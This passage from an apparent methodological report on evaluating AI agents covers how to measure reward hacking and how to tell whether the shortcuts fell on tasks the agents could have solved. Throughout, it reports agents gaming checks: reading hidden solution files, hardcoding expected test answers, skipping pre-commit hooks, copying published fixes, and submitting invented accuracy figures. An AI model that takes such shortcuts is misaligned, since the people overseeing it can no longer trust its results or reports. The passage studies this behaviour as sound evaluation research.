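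Ability to do the work honestly probably explains little of the difference, because honest work could almost never pass the automatic checker on at least three of the four kinds of task. The protein checker accepted only the planted sequences, the writing checker only text nearly identical to the reference, and the photograph checker used random coordinates. The comparison therefore matches difficulty by making the honest solve rate close to zero for every model, so it provides no evidence about what the models would do on tasks they could solve.

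The average also hides differences between tasks. On the full set of protein-design examples, GPT-5 cheated in 5% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 70%. On creative writing, GPT-5 cheated in 95% and GPT-6 Astra in 35%.

Comparing only the runs in which an agent found the clue doesn't make the models fully comparable, because finding it depends partly on the agent's behaviour, and an agent inclined to cheat may search harder. If one model finds clues only by looking for them and another comes across them by accident, the first will probably have the higher cheating rate in these runs, even if both would act the same way when shown the clue. Putting the clue in a file that every agent must read to do the task would give a better comparison.

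The scaffold should also be the same, since it determines how an agent searches and what it sees. When Phan and colleagues moved six models from their developers' own scaffolds to a general one, Muse Spark 1.3's average cheating rate rose from 41.6% to 96.6%. GPT-6 Astra's average barely changed, from 51.7% to 49.2%, but its rate on mathematical research fell from 90% to 50% and its rate on board games rose from 25% to 57.5%. They don't report how much of these changes came from the models finding more or fewer clues.

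Time and memory also affect opportunity. Roth and colleagues had three models play ten games of Wordle in a row, with memory of the earlier games. The models often needed several games to find the solution file, and after using it once they almost always used it again. An evaluator who gave one model a single game and another model ten would find more shortcuts in the second model's runs, even if both were equally prone to cheating.

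Difficulty also affects opportunity, because an agent that is stuck keeps working, opens more files and is more likely to come across a shortcut. A higher shortcut rate on hard tasks could therefore mean that the agent is more willing to take shortcuts when it struggles, or only that it finds more of them. Recording when the agent first saw the shortcut helps separate these explanations.

### How shortcut rates change with difficulty

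Researchers have mostly studied the effect of difficulty by making a task harder in steps, without measuring the honest solve rate at each step. (The Reward Hacking Benchmark, a set of tasks for agents that use tools, also has harder variants.) Roth and colleagues did this with three games, at five levels of difficulty each:

- Wordle, with the number of guesses falling from six to two
- Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks, with three to seven disks
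- the 15-puzzle, a sliding-tile puzzle, with 5 to 50 random moves to undo

Five models each played every version ten times. In every game, they could read a hidden solution file or exploit a planted bug in the rules. With only ten runs, a measured rate of 50% has a standard error of about 16 points, so the overall rise in shortcuts for most models and games is more reliable than the change between any two consecutive versions.

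Part of the rise may be because the shortcuts become more valuable. Tower of Hanoi takes at least 7 moves with three disks and at least 127 with seven, and the planted bug lets a player finish in far fewer. The bug therefore saves more work in the harder versions, even for a model that could solve them all.

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse et al., 2026) provides enough detail to compare shortcut rates with honest performance. The researchers gave models 1,000 logic problems about trains, split equally into four difficulty tiers. The models had to find a rule that explains which trains go east, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". A simple grader checks only whether the answer gives the right direction for each train, so a model can pass by listing the eastbound trains. To detect this, the researchers graded each answer again after renaming the trains, which makes a list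 fail but doesn't affect a rule.

Together, the models took 40 shortcuts on the easier half of the problems and 458 on the harder half. One small model, GPT-5 Nano, took about three quarters of them. The other models took 4 on the easier half and 128 on the harder half. But 11 of the 16 model configurations took no shortcuts, including some that failed nearly all the hard problems. The table gives the results for six configurations in the two harder tiers. "Effort" is a setting for how much the model reasons before answering.

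| Model | Medium tier: solved honestly | Medium tier: shortcuts | Hard tier: solved honestly | Hard tier: shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77% | 1.2% | 50% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5 Mini, high effort | 74% | 9.2% | 44% | 23.6% |
| GPT-5 Mini, medium effort | 50% | 5.6% | 23% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini, low effort | 26% | 0% | 8% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 12% | 58.8% | 3% | 73.6% |
| OLMo-3 32B | 11% | 0% | 2% | 0% |

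Difficulty alone can't explain how often a model takes shortcuts. In the medium tier, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini at high effort solved almost the same share of problems honestly, but GPT-5 Mini took 23 shortcuts and GPT-5 took 3. GPT-5 solved far fewer problems in the hard tier, but it didn't take more shortcuts there.

The honest solve rates in the table count every shortcut as a failure, so they may be too low. For GPT-5 Mini at high effort, the true honest solve rate in the medium tier is between about 74% and 83%, still close to GPT-5's. For GPT-5 Nano in the hard tier, the rate could be anywhere from 3% to 77%. Telling the model that the grader will rename the trains would be an easy way to set up a clean run.

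The results for GPT-5 Mini also show that difficulty can fall while the opportunity for shortcuts grows. More effort raised its honest solve rate in the hard tier from 8% to 44%, but its shortcuts across the four tiers also rose, from none to more than 80. Helff and colleagues suggest that the extra reasoning may help the model discover that a list will pass.

In an experiment with Qwen3-Coder-30B, a coding model that doesn't reason before it acts, shortcuts did not detectably increase as the task became harder. The agent had to make a small change to a Python project and set up a pre-commit hook, a script that checks the code and prevents the change from being saved if it finds errors. The project already contained errors, and the agent had instructions to fix any that came up. It could fix them, take a shortcut by disabling or skipping the hook, or stop without saving. The experimenters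 varied the number of errors and ran the task 100 times at each setting.

| Runs out of 100 | 10 errors | 51 errors | 258 errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed the errors and saved the change | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Got around the hook | 25 | 33 | 22 |
| Stopped without saving | 58 | 64 | 76 |
| Stopped without editing any code | 1 | 50 | 71 |
| Median steps before stopping | 56 | 20 | 17 |

As the number of errors increased, the agent gave up sooner and more often, but it didn't clearly cheat more. With 100 runs per setting, the experiment could reliably detect only changes of about 19 points or more, so it could have missed a moderate rise in cheating. It also compared hard tasks with harder ones, so it would not show a rise between easy and hard tasks. Even with 10 errors, only 15 runs ended in an honest success, and repairing 258 errors would take more than the 100 steps allowed.

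The choice of denominator could have reversed the finding. Among runs that saved a change, the share that got around the hook rose from 25 of 40 (63%) to all 33 and then all 22. An evaluator who looked only at completed work would have reported this rise without seeing that it happened because honest completions disappeared. Evaluators should therefore report abandoned runs alongside shortcuts and honest solves.

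The agent's effort also depended on how the prompt described the grading. With 258 errors, the agent began a repair and checked it in 41 of 100 runs when the prompt promised partial credit, and in 1 of 100 when the prompt said only a complete repair would count. The agent got around the hook in 12 runs under each description. The open and clean conditions should therefore describe the grading in the same words, or a difference in effort could be mistaken for an effect of the shortcut.

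How hard a task sounds can affect how often agents cheat, even if its actual difficulty stays the same. Phan and colleagues repeated an evaluation in which an agent plays chess against Stockfish, a very strong chess program, and can secretly ask another chess program for moves. The original prompt said the purpose was to measure the agent's ability to beat the best chess algorithms. They changed the stated purpose to measuring its chess ability "with other players" and left everything else the same, including the opponent. Over 20 games with each prompt, GPT-6 Astra's cheating rate fell from 90% to 15%, and Claude Fable 5.1's fell from 30% to zero. Phan and colleagues argue that the original prompt asked for something obviously impossible, which left the agents unsure what was expected of them. Grouping tasks by honest solve rate would not have revealed this effect, because an agent's chance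 of beating Stockfish honestly was presumably near zero with either prompt.

### Falling rates on a fixed benchmark

A fixed benchmark is usually easier for newer models. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) gave coding agents 154 difficult programming problems and left the tests where the agents could read or edit them. The rate of shortcuts showed no significant overall trend over time, but among Anthropic's reasoning models it fell with newer releases and as the models solved more of the problems. The paper cautions that shortcuts may have moved to harder tasks, which the benchmark doesn't contain, rather than become rarer.

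Suppose the second model in the two-model example is an older release and the first is its successor. The overall shortcut rate falls from 32% to 14% only because the newer model can solve more of the tasks. If the evaluator then replaces easy tasks with hard ones until the newer model can also solve only 40%, its shortcut rate returns to 32%.

Gabor and colleagues also found some evidence that agents take more shortcuts when honest work can't succeed. Nine of their problems were ambiguous, usually because the tests accepted only one of several correct answers, so a correct program could fail. The table shows how often each agent hardcoded expected test answers into its program.

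| Agent | Hardcoded answers on 145 ordinary problems | Hardcoded answers on 9 ambiguous problems |
|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5) | 1 | 4 |
| Claude Code (Claude Sonnet 4) | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini CLI (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 0 | 2 |

Nine problems give only a rough estimate. Codex's four cases, for example, are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 14% to 79%. The ambiguous problems also differ from ordinary ones in more than difficulty. An agent that has written a correct program may see hardcoding the expected answer as a reasonable way to deal with a faulty test, a justification it would not have on an ordinary problem it had failed to solve.

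To find out whether newer models take fewer shortcuts on equally difficult tasks, an evaluator can group tasks by how often each model solves them without shortcuts, and keep adding harder tasks so that each new model has some in every group. If the shortcut rate falls within each group while the shortcuts remain as easy to find, the models' behaviour has changed. If only the overall shortcut rate falls, the tasks have become easier for the models.

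## Calculating how many shortcuts fell on solvable tasks

Suppose an evaluator knows a model's shortcut rate, *s*, and honest solve rate, *p*, on every task in a set. To estimate what share of its shortcut runs would have succeeded honestly, the evaluator averages the honest solve rates, giving each task a weight equal to its shortcut rate:

expected share = Σ(*s* × *p*) / Σ*s*

Here Σ means a sum over all tasks. With one open run per task, Σ*s* is the expected number of shortcut runs, and Σ(*s* × *p*) is the expected number of those that would have passed with the shortcut closed.

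The formula assumes that, within a task, whether the agent takes the shortcut is independent of whether that run would have succeeded without it. On the duration task, this means that the runs in which the agent copies the list would have produced working parsers as often as its other runs, had it not copied the list.

### An example with 100 tasks

In a hypothetical example, a model attempts 100 tasks once each with the shortcut available. The tasks fall into three groups, and every attempt that uses the shortcut passes the grader.

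| Tasks | Honest solve rate, *p* | Shortcut rate, *s* | Expected shortcut runs | Of these, would have succeeded honestly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 12 | 10.8 |
| 25 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 10 | 4 |
| 15 | 0 | 0.8 | 12 | 0 |
| 100 | | | 34 | 14.8 (44%) |

The model's average honest solve rate over all 100 tasks is 64%. Using that figure would overstate the share of shortcuts that fell on solvable tasks, because the model takes more shortcuts on tasks it finds harder. Real models often show this pattern. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compares standard and harder variants of the same tasks, with the same exploits available in both, and none of its 13 models had a lower exploit rate on the harder variants.

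Using pass@5 instead of *p* raises the share to 62%. About four fifths of the increase comes from the middle group, where five attempts raise the chance of a solution from 40% to 92%. The 62% reflects what the model could do in five fresh attempts, not what would have happened in the run where it took the shortcut.

Most shortcuts fell on tasks the model can solve when solvability is judged over five attempts, even though the shortcut rate is four times as high in the hardest group as in the easiest. There are four times as many easy tasks as impossible ones, so each group produced 12 shortcuts. A shortcut rate that rises with difficulty therefore doesn't show that most shortcuts happen because the model can't solve the task honestly.

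An evaluator who has already classified the tasks can also count shortcuts directly. If "solvable" means at least a 50% chance of success in one attempt, 12 of the 34 shortcuts (35%) fell on solvable tasks. If it means at least a 50% chance within five attempts, 22 (65%) did.

### Shortcuts in runs that are going badly

Independence fails if an agent takes shortcuts mainly when a run is going badly. The shortcut runs are then worse than average for their task, so the formula overestimates the share. It underestimates the share if mainly the most thorough runs find the leaked answer.

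In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) found some evidence of the first problem. They identified a pattern in models' internal activity that distinguishes stories about tasks going badly from stories about tasks going well, and tracked it while models worked on programming problems. They report 39 runs of Qwen3.6-27B on one solvable problem. In 5, the model called a forbidden function that returns the answer, in 15 it solved the problem at its first submission, and in 19 it failed without cheating. The "going badly" signal rose before the five shortcuts.

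If taking a shortcut were independent of whether the model could solve the task, those five runs would have the same success rate as the 34 honest ones, 44%, and about two of them would count as lost successes. But the rising signal suggests that all five followed a failed submission. If so, they are better compared with the 19 honest runs that also failed at first. None of those recovered, so the number of lost successes may be zero. Five runs are too few to decide between these estimates, and the signal behaved differently in another model, GPT-OSS-20B, where it was high throughout the shortcut runs instead of rising, and about as high in the honest failures.

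An agent that takes a shortcut before trying anything can't be reacting to a failed attempt, so the timing of shortcuts is also informative. *BenchShield* (2026) analyses 456 agent runs and reports that the median first attempt at an exploit came 60% of the way through the run, after legitimate work. Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) found much earlier shortcuts in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*. They left the reference solution and tests in a folder with a note telling agents not to explore it. In 160 runs where agents opened those files, half of the first accesses came in the first quarter of the run.

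An agent may still take an early shortcut because the instructions make the task look hard. That doesn't violate independence, since the task is equally hard in every run and *p* already reflects its difficulty. Independence fails when the shortcut depends on something particular to the run. In one trace from the Terminal Bench experiment, Claude Opus 5 starts searching for a password with a long word list, estimates that the search will take hours, and then reads the reference solution, which uses a faster method. A fresh run might have started with the faster method and succeeded.

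### Limits without independence

If the evaluator drops the independence assumption, *s* and *p* still limit the answer. For each task, the probability that a run both takes the shortcut and would have succeeded honestly lies between

max(0, *s* + *p* − 1) and min(*s*, *p*)

The upper limit holds because the overlap can't be larger than either rate. The lower limit matters when *s* and *p* add up to more than 1. On each of the 60 easy tasks, the model takes the shortcut in 20% of runs but would fail without it in only 10%. Even if it took the shortcut in every run that was going to fail, half of its shortcut runs would have succeeded without the shortcut.

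| Honest solve rate | Expected shortcut runs | Fewest that would have succeeded | With independence | Most that would have succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 12 | 6 | 10.8 | 12 |
| 0.4 | 10 | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| 0 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All tasks | 34 | 6 (18%) | 14.8 (44%) | 22 (65%) |

Statisticians call these the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds. *Probabilities of Causation for Continuous Outcomes* (2026) notes that they are often wide because they allow any relationship between the two outcomes. Courts face a similar problem when they ask whether an exposure caused one person's injury, because nobody can observe the same person both with and without the exposure. *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013) warns that a lower limit below 50% doesn't show that the probability itself is below 50%. Similarly, the 18% in the example isn't evidence that most of the shortcuts replaced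 failures.

The evaluator should calculate the limits for each task, or for groups of similar tasks, and then add them up. The overall rates in the example, a 34% shortcut rate and a 64% honest solve rate, are on their own consistent with any share of the shortcuts, from 0% to 100%, having fallen on solvable tasks.

However, a single open run isn't enough to estimate a task's shortcut rate. If the evaluator enters *s* = 1 for tasks where the model took the shortcut and *s* = 0 for the rest, the upper and lower limits become equal and the uncertainty seems to disappear. The evaluator has to do more open runs or, as in the example, pool tasks with similar honest solve rates.

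*Bounds and Identification of Joint Probabilities of Potential Outcomes and Observed Variables* (2026) explains that additional measurements can tighten the limits in problems of this kind. For example, an evaluator might record, in both conditions, whether the agent's first test passed, as long as that test ran before the agent could have reached the shortcut. The evaluator could then calculate separate limits for runs where the test passed and runs where it failed.

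The honest passes in the open runs are another clue. In the example, the model should solve 64 of the 100 tasks in the clean condition. If it solves 49 honestly in the open condition, the remaining 15 successes must come from the runs that took the shortcut. At the lower limit there would be 58 honest passes in the open condition, and at the upper limit 42. The share is therefore

(expected clean solves − honest passes in open runs) / shortcut runs

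This is the earlier formula for *p*, solved for *q*. It doesn't require independence, but it still assumes that closing the shortcut doesn't affect the other runs. The estimate is also noisy because it subtracts one count from another. For the example's 100 tasks, with one open run each, its 95% interval would be about 25% to 62% even if the evaluator knew every honest solve rate exactly. Ten open runs per task would narrow that to about 38% to 49%.

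### Restarting just before the shortcut

Restarting the agent from just before the shortcut, as already suggested for late shortcuts, gives more direct evidence. The agent continues with the shortcut removed and only the rest of its budget, so the success rate reflects the state of that run instead of the task's average. Continuing each shortcut run several times and averaging the results gives an estimate of the share without assuming independence.

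*MiRL* (2026) describes a training method that restarts an agent from just before it misbehaved. Saving the whole environment at every step would take too much storage, so the method rebuilds it by rerunning the recorded commands in a fresh container. It keeps the restart only if every command returns exactly the same output as before. An evaluator could replay the commands with the shortcut still in place, so that the outputs match, then remove the shortcut before the model takes over. Some runs will fail to match because their output contains times or random numbers, so the evaluator should report how many shortcut runs could not be restarted.

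One continuation per run isn't enough, because small accidents can decide the outcome. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) describes another training method, which branches a run at a chosen turn and compares the results. In one case, the original run failed because of a typo in an error message, while a branch from the same turn happened to use the right wording and passed.

The evaluator also has to decide how far back to restart the run. An agent that has already seen the name of the answer file may spend the restarted run looking for that file. Restarting before the agent saw the name avoids this but discards more of its work. Deleting the plan to cheat from the agent's reasoning may not help, since *Thought Branches* (2025) found that reasoning models often regenerate an idea after researchers remove it.

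Suppose that in the example the continuations succeed 75% of the time for the 12 shortcut runs on easy tasks, 20% of the time for the 10 in the middle group, and never for the other 12. About 11 of the 34 shortcut runs, or 32%, would have succeeded without the shortcut. This is below the 44% from the formula, which would suggest that the model tends to take the shortcut when a run is going badly. If only some of the runs can be restarted, the middle group should come first because its limits are furthest apart.

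### The re-solve rate and its control

The re-solve rate is simpler to calculate. The model gets only one clean run on each task it passed by a shortcut, and the rate is the share of those tasks it then solves. In the example, the expected rate is 44%, the same as the formula gives, because each rerun succeeds with probability *p*.

A failed rerun doesn't prove that the model can't solve the task. If its honest solve rate on a task is 0.8, it will still fail one rerun in five on average. In the example, 19.2 of the 34 reruns should fail, but 7.2 of those failures fall on tasks that the model can sometimes solve. A successful rerun can also mislead, because it starts without the mistakes the model may have made before taking the shortcut. The re-solve rate can therefore be read as the share of shortcut runs that would have succeeded only if, within each task, taking a shortcut is independent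 of whether the run would otherwise have succeeded.

Ordinary reruns change many results. *AgentLens* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, repeated the same configuration five times on 32 test cases. The agent passed 15 cases every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on the other 16, although its overall quality score hardly moved. The figures that Bjarnason and colleagues report for SWE-bench Verified imply that if Devstral-2 solves a task in one run, it has about a 77% chance of solving it in all of the next four. The chance is 45% for DeepSWE-preview.

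The re-solve rate therefore needs a control. Evaluators can get one by using the same clean condition to rerun the tasks that the model passed without shortcuts. In the example, the model passes 49.2 tasks without shortcuts in the open condition and should solve 84% of them again. The 44% re-solve rate for shortcut tasks should be compared with that 84% instead of with 100%.

The control tasks are easier on average, so the 40-point gap between the two rates doesn't measure the effect of the shortcut. The evaluator should compare the rates within groups of similar difficulty, using a separate set of clean runs to form the groups. In the middle group, the expected re-solve rate is 40% for both kinds of task.

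A low control rate can also mean that closing the shortcut damaged the tasks. To tell damage from chance, the evaluator can also rerun some of the honest passes in the original open condition and check the new runs for shortcuts. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses a similar null test, comparing two samples from the same model when the true difference is zero. *WatchPoint* (2026), a study of web-development agents, had a natural null test because two of its setups were identical until after the first attempt. Even at temperature zero, first-attempt results differed between the two setups on 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%).

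### Pairing the outcomes

A table that pairs each task's open result with its clean result shows the reruns most clearly. It should include every task, even those the model failed in the open condition. The table gives the expected counts in the example, with one run per task in each condition.

| Open result | Solved in clean run | Failed in clean run | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed by shortcut | 14.8 | 19.2 | 34.0 |
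| Passed honestly | 41.3 | 7.9 | 49.2 |
| Failed | 7.9 | 8.9 | 16.8 |
| Total | 64.0 | 36.0 | 100 |

Among the runs without shortcuts, 7.9 passes become failures and 7.9 failures become passes by chance, so these changes cancel. No new passes offset the 19.2 failures in the shortcut row, which account for the whole fall in passes from 83.2 to 64. An evaluator who reran only the passes would find 27.1 new failures and might wrongly attribute all of them to the loss of the shortcut.

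In Dan and colleagues' comparison of two scaffolds, GLM-5.3 solved 15 tasks only with the first and 21 only with the second. These 36 differences, out of 642 results, did not make the scaffolds' scores significantly different. Dan and colleagues also cite a separate repair of SWE-Bench Pro that blocked leaks. After that repair, 186 of one model's passes became failures, and only 15 of its failures became passes.

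McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results, checks whether such an imbalance could be chance. It uses only the tasks whose result changed. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) found that the mid-*p* version performs well, while the usual exact test is too cautious and the common large-sample approximation often gives more false alarms than it should. With the example's counts rounded to 27 and 8, the mid-*p* test gives a *p*-value of about 0.001 (this *p* is unrelated to the honest solve rate). That is strong evidence that closing the shortcut lowered the pass rate, but the test doesn't estimate how many shortcuts fell on solvable tasks.

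Repeated runs make the paired comparison more precise. When Dan and colleagues analysed three models in three scaffolds, differences between tasks accounted for 32% of the variation in whether a run passed, and differences specific to a task and run accounted for 65%. Running the same tasks in both conditions reduces the noise from differences between tasks, and averaging several runs per task reduces the rest. On the 164 problems of HumanEval, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) puts the standard error of a paired comparison at about 4 percentage points, or 1 to 2 points with averaging. With several runs per task, the evaluator should compare each task's average pass rate in the two conditions instead of using McNemar's test.

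### Confidence intervals

Several runs of one task are not independent evidence about the whole set of tasks. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows why pooling repeated answers gives the wrong standard error. He considers a simple formula sufficient for an average score and reserves resampling for complicated estimators, which would include the share of shortcuts on solvable tasks. For that share, an evaluator can resample whole tasks:

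1. Draw 100 tasks at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, so that some tasks appear several times and others not at all.
2. Keep all the open and clean runs of each drawn task together.
3. Recalculate the share, the limits without independence and the re-solve rates.
4. Repeat this several thousand times, and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results for each quantity.

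Suppose the evaluator in the example makes one open run and five clean runs per task. Resampling whole tasks would give a 95% interval of roughly 30% to 57% for the share. Treating the 170 clean runs on the 34 shortcut tasks as independent would give about 36% to 51%, which is too narrow.

More clean runs would hardly help, since even knowing every honest solve rate exactly would only narrow the interval to about 31% to 56%. Most of the uncertainty comes from having only 34 shortcut runs. Ten open runs and five clean runs per task would give an interval of about 34% to 53%. All four intervals assume independence, so the evaluator should report them alongside the wider limits that don't require this assumption.

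Tasks can also be related, for example when several come from the same software project and share a leak. The evaluator should then resample whole projects. Miller found that accounting for related questions tripled the standard error on one reading test, where many questions were about the same passage. If the tasks come from only a few projects, even an interval computed this way will be unreliable, and showing the results for each project is better.

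The choice of weights can also change the result. When Prasad and colleagues moved GPT-5.4 to a shared scaffold, its shortcut rate rose by 7.1 percentage points over 112 pairs of runs. When they weighted their 18 combinations of task, size and prompt equally, the rise was 4.7 points (95% interval −3.8 to 13.2). An evaluator should therefore say whether each run, task or group of tasks counts equally.

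### What to report

- The model, scaffold, budget and method of closing the shortcut, with any differences between the open and clean conditions.
- For each task, the numbers of open runs that ended in a shortcut, an honest pass or a failure, and the numbers of clean runs and clean solves. The report should also state how many shortcuts failed to pass.
- The share of shortcut runs that would have succeeded honestly, using *p*, and the corresponding figure for any larger *k* chosen in advance.
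- The definition of a solvable task, and the numbers of shortcuts on solvable, unsolvable and undecided tasks.
- The limits without independence, the estimate from honest passes in the open runs, and the results of any restarts, including how many runs could not be restarted.
- The re-solve rate for shortcut tasks next to the rate for honestly passed tasks, by difficulty group.
- The full paired table, including tasks that the model failed in the open condition.
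- Confidence intervals from resampling whole tasks or projects, with the number of units resampled and the weights used.

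## What reruns with the shortcut closed have found

Published reruns suggest that coding models can honestly solve most of the tasks on which they copied a fix. On SWE-Bench Pro, one comparison gives a re-solve rate of 68% and another implies about 74%. On hard science questions, however, models that were told not to guess mostly declined to answer instead of finding an honest solution. Few studies report enough to calculate a re-solve rate directly, and many give only one score with the shortcut open and another with it closed.

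### Copied fixes on SWE-Bench Pro

Dan and colleagues report the most direct result. With GitHub blocked, a frontier model still solved 237 of the 351 cases it had passed by copying from GitHub, a re-solve rate of 68% (95% interval 62% to 72%).

They describe this comparison in a single clause. They don't name the model, say how many attempts it had at each task, or report how often it passed again on tasks it had solved honestly, so nobody can tell how many of the 114 losses were due to chance.

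Faulty tasks may also explain some of the losses. The comparison came before the last rounds of repair, when many tests still required unstated behaviour. A copied fix would include that behaviour, but an honest solution might not. Dan and colleagues looked at 27 tasks with repaired instructions. No system they tried had solved the original versions of 18 of them, and all the frontier systems now solve 15. The re-solve rate might therefore have been higher than 68% on sound tasks.

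Their later runs of Claude Opus 5 support this. With the network open, Opus 5 contacted code-hosting sites in 32 of its 642 runs on the repaired benchmark, and in 25 of those it downloaded the project it was supposed to fix. With the network closed, it failed four of the 642 tasks. Even if all four failures were among the 32 tasks where it had contacted those sites, it solved at least 28 of the 32 (88%) without access to them. This figure shows how many of these tasks the model can solve. It isn't a true re-solve rate, because a run that contacted a site may not have copied a fix, and Dan and colleagues don't say how many of the 32 runs passed.

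In SWE-Bench Pro Verified, the separate repair they cite, one model lost 186 passes and gained 15. If the comparison covered all 731 public tasks, the net loss of 171 would be 23 percentage points. The small number of new passes suggests that chance explains few of the losses. But calculating the re-solve rate requires knowing how many of the original passes relied on a leak. Assuming every loss was on a copied task, the same 186 losses would mean a re-solve rate of 7% if the model had copied 200 fixes and 54% if it had copied 400.

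### Cursor's strict harness

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, measured how often a model copied and how far its score fell. Jain describes the test in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*. An auditing agent read 731 SWE-Bench Pro runs by Claude Opus 4.8 at its "Max" effort setting, without seeing which runs had passed. It found that the model had looked up the published fix on the web in 57% of runs and taken it from the project's history in 9%. Among successful runs, 63% had retrieved the fix.

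Cursor then reran the benchmark in what it calls a strict harness. The harness replaces the project's history with a single entry and blocks network access except to approved package registries, where programmers download software libraries. The score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

A fall of 14 points looks small when 63% of the successes relied on a retrieved fix. The two figures fit together if the model could solve most of those tasks anyway:

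1. Retrieved fixes account for 63% of the 87.1% of tasks passed, or 54.9% of all tasks. The other passes account for 32.2%.
2. If closing the shortcut made no difference to the other tasks, they also contribute 32.2 points to the clean score.
3. The remaining 40.8 points of the clean score must come from tasks where the model had retrieved the fix.
4. Dividing 40.8 by 54.9 gives an implied re-solve rate of about 74%.

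This calculation assumes that the auditor was right and that both scores cover the same tasks. It also assumes that chance gains and losses on the other tasks cancel out, and that the strict harness didn't remove anything needed to solve the tasks without the shortcut.

The result doesn't depend heavily on the auditor's exact figure. If the model had retrieved the fix in 50% of its successes, the implied re-solve rate would be 68%, and at 75% it would be 78%. The re-solve rate also has a lower limit of 51%, regardless of how many of the other tasks the model solved in the clean condition. If it solved all of them, they would contribute 45.1 points, leaving 27.9 points for the tasks with retrieved fixes.

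The implied 74% is close to the model's clean score on the whole benchmark, 73.0%. On these figures, the tasks that Opus 4.8 passed by copying were about as hard for it as the rest.

Jain gives no audit figure for Composer 2.5, Cursor's own model, whose score fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. If Composer had retrieved as large a share of its successes as Opus 4.8, its re-solve rate would be 56% on the same assumptions. Even if it had retrieved all of them, the rate would be only 72%. Composer therefore seems to have been less able than Opus 4.8 to replace copied fixes with its own.

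For the older Claude Opus 4.6, the gap was under one point. A gap reflects only the passes that a model gained through shortcuts and can't repeat without them, so it doesn't measure how often the model takes shortcuts. A model that copied every answer but could have solved every task would have no gap. The gaps alone therefore don't support the conclusion Jain draws from them, that newer models take far more shortcuts than older ones. An audit of Opus 4.6's open runs would show whether it rarely copied or often copied answers to tasks it could have solved.

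The gaps show how much shortcuts distort comparisons between models. Cursor ran more models on SWE-bench Multilingual, a similar benchmark that covers several programming languages.

| Model and effort setting | Open score | Clean score | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, max | 91.16% | 82.03% | 9.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, high | 83.09% | 79.26% | 3.8 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.15% | 71.60% | 7.5 |
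| GPT-5.4, extra high | 79.00% | 75.20% | 3.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, max | 76.33% | 76.06% | 0.3 |

At the max setting, Opus 4.8 beats Opus 4.6 by almost 15 points in the open condition but by only 6 in the clean one. Composer 2.5 and GPT-5.4 are nearly level in the open condition, but GPT-5.4 leads by 3.6 points in the clean one.

Cursor was testing its own product against competitors' models, and it recommends private benchmarks such as the one it runs, but it also reports that its own model had the largest gap on SWE-Bench Pro. Access to package registries is a more specific concern, because an agent might still download a newer release of the library it is repairing, as CAISI saw o3 do, unless Cursor's filter also limits versions. That would inflate the clean score and the implied re-solve rate.

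The size of the gaps also depends on the instructions. Jain notes that the model tried to find the fix more often when Cursor told it to work without stopping.

### Hardening with no clear loss of success

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* covers other kinds of shortcut. It tests 13 models on multi-step tasks in four areas: processing data, investigating server logs, speeding up programs and reconstructing damaged datasets. The agents have no network access, but the ordinary version of each task leaves shortcuts available. In one task, the agent has to search a 50-megabyte log for certain records, which takes about eight commands. An o3 run found an index file meant for the grader and copied the answer in two commands. After the index was removed, o3 solved the task without a shortcut.

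Four changes closed shortcuts: moving the grader out of the agent's reach, removing files the task didn't need, checking that the agent had done each step, and randomising details such as file names. Each change alone cut the exploit rate from 6.5% to between 3.8% and 5.2%. Together, they cut it to 0.8%, while the success rate barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%.

These figures don't establish a re-solve rate of nearly 100%. The exploit rate counts every run in which the model tried an exploit, whether or not it succeeded. The success rate comes from a separate check on hidden data, which some exploits fail. In one example, a model invented accuracy figures for a machine-learning program and submitted an empty file as the program. The submission passed the visible checks but failed the hidden one.

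What the steady success rate shows depends on how many exploit runs also passed the hidden check, which the paper doesn't report. If most passed, the steady rate would mean that the models solved nearly all of those tasks honestly once the exploits were removed. If most failed, removing the exploits wouldn't lower the success rate even if the models could solve none of those tasks. The paper also doesn't explain why the 13 models' listed exploit rates average 4.6% when the starting rate in the hardening test is 6.5%.

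The benchmark also has harder variants of its tasks, with more data, tighter limits and stricter checks. On these, the exploit rate rose for all 13 models, by 1.2 to 8.4 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate went from zero to 1.8%, and o3's from 11.8% to 19.6%. Honest solutions took a median of 23 commands, compared with 12 on the standard tasks. The paper attributes the rise to this extra work, since it considers the available exploits unchanged. But the harder variants also contain more decoy files, which the paper elsewhere lists among the material that agents might exploit, so part of the rise could come from there being more to exploit.

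In tests where agents completed several steps in a row, exploits became much more common once the sequence reached a fifth step. In all four areas, that is the first step whose grade depends on data the agent can't see, so the agent can't check whether it has succeeded before submitting.

### Forbidding shortcuts on science problems

The main evidence against high re-solve rates is *Right Answer, Wrong Method* by Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026). They tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, some from competitions and some from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions. A shortcut here means reaching the right answer without the reasoning the problem is meant to test.

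One problem is to find the six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. A model estimated that the primes must be near 200,162, tested the numbers around that value and found the right six. Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut because the problem was supposed to require number theory, though someone who only wanted the primes might consider it a good method.

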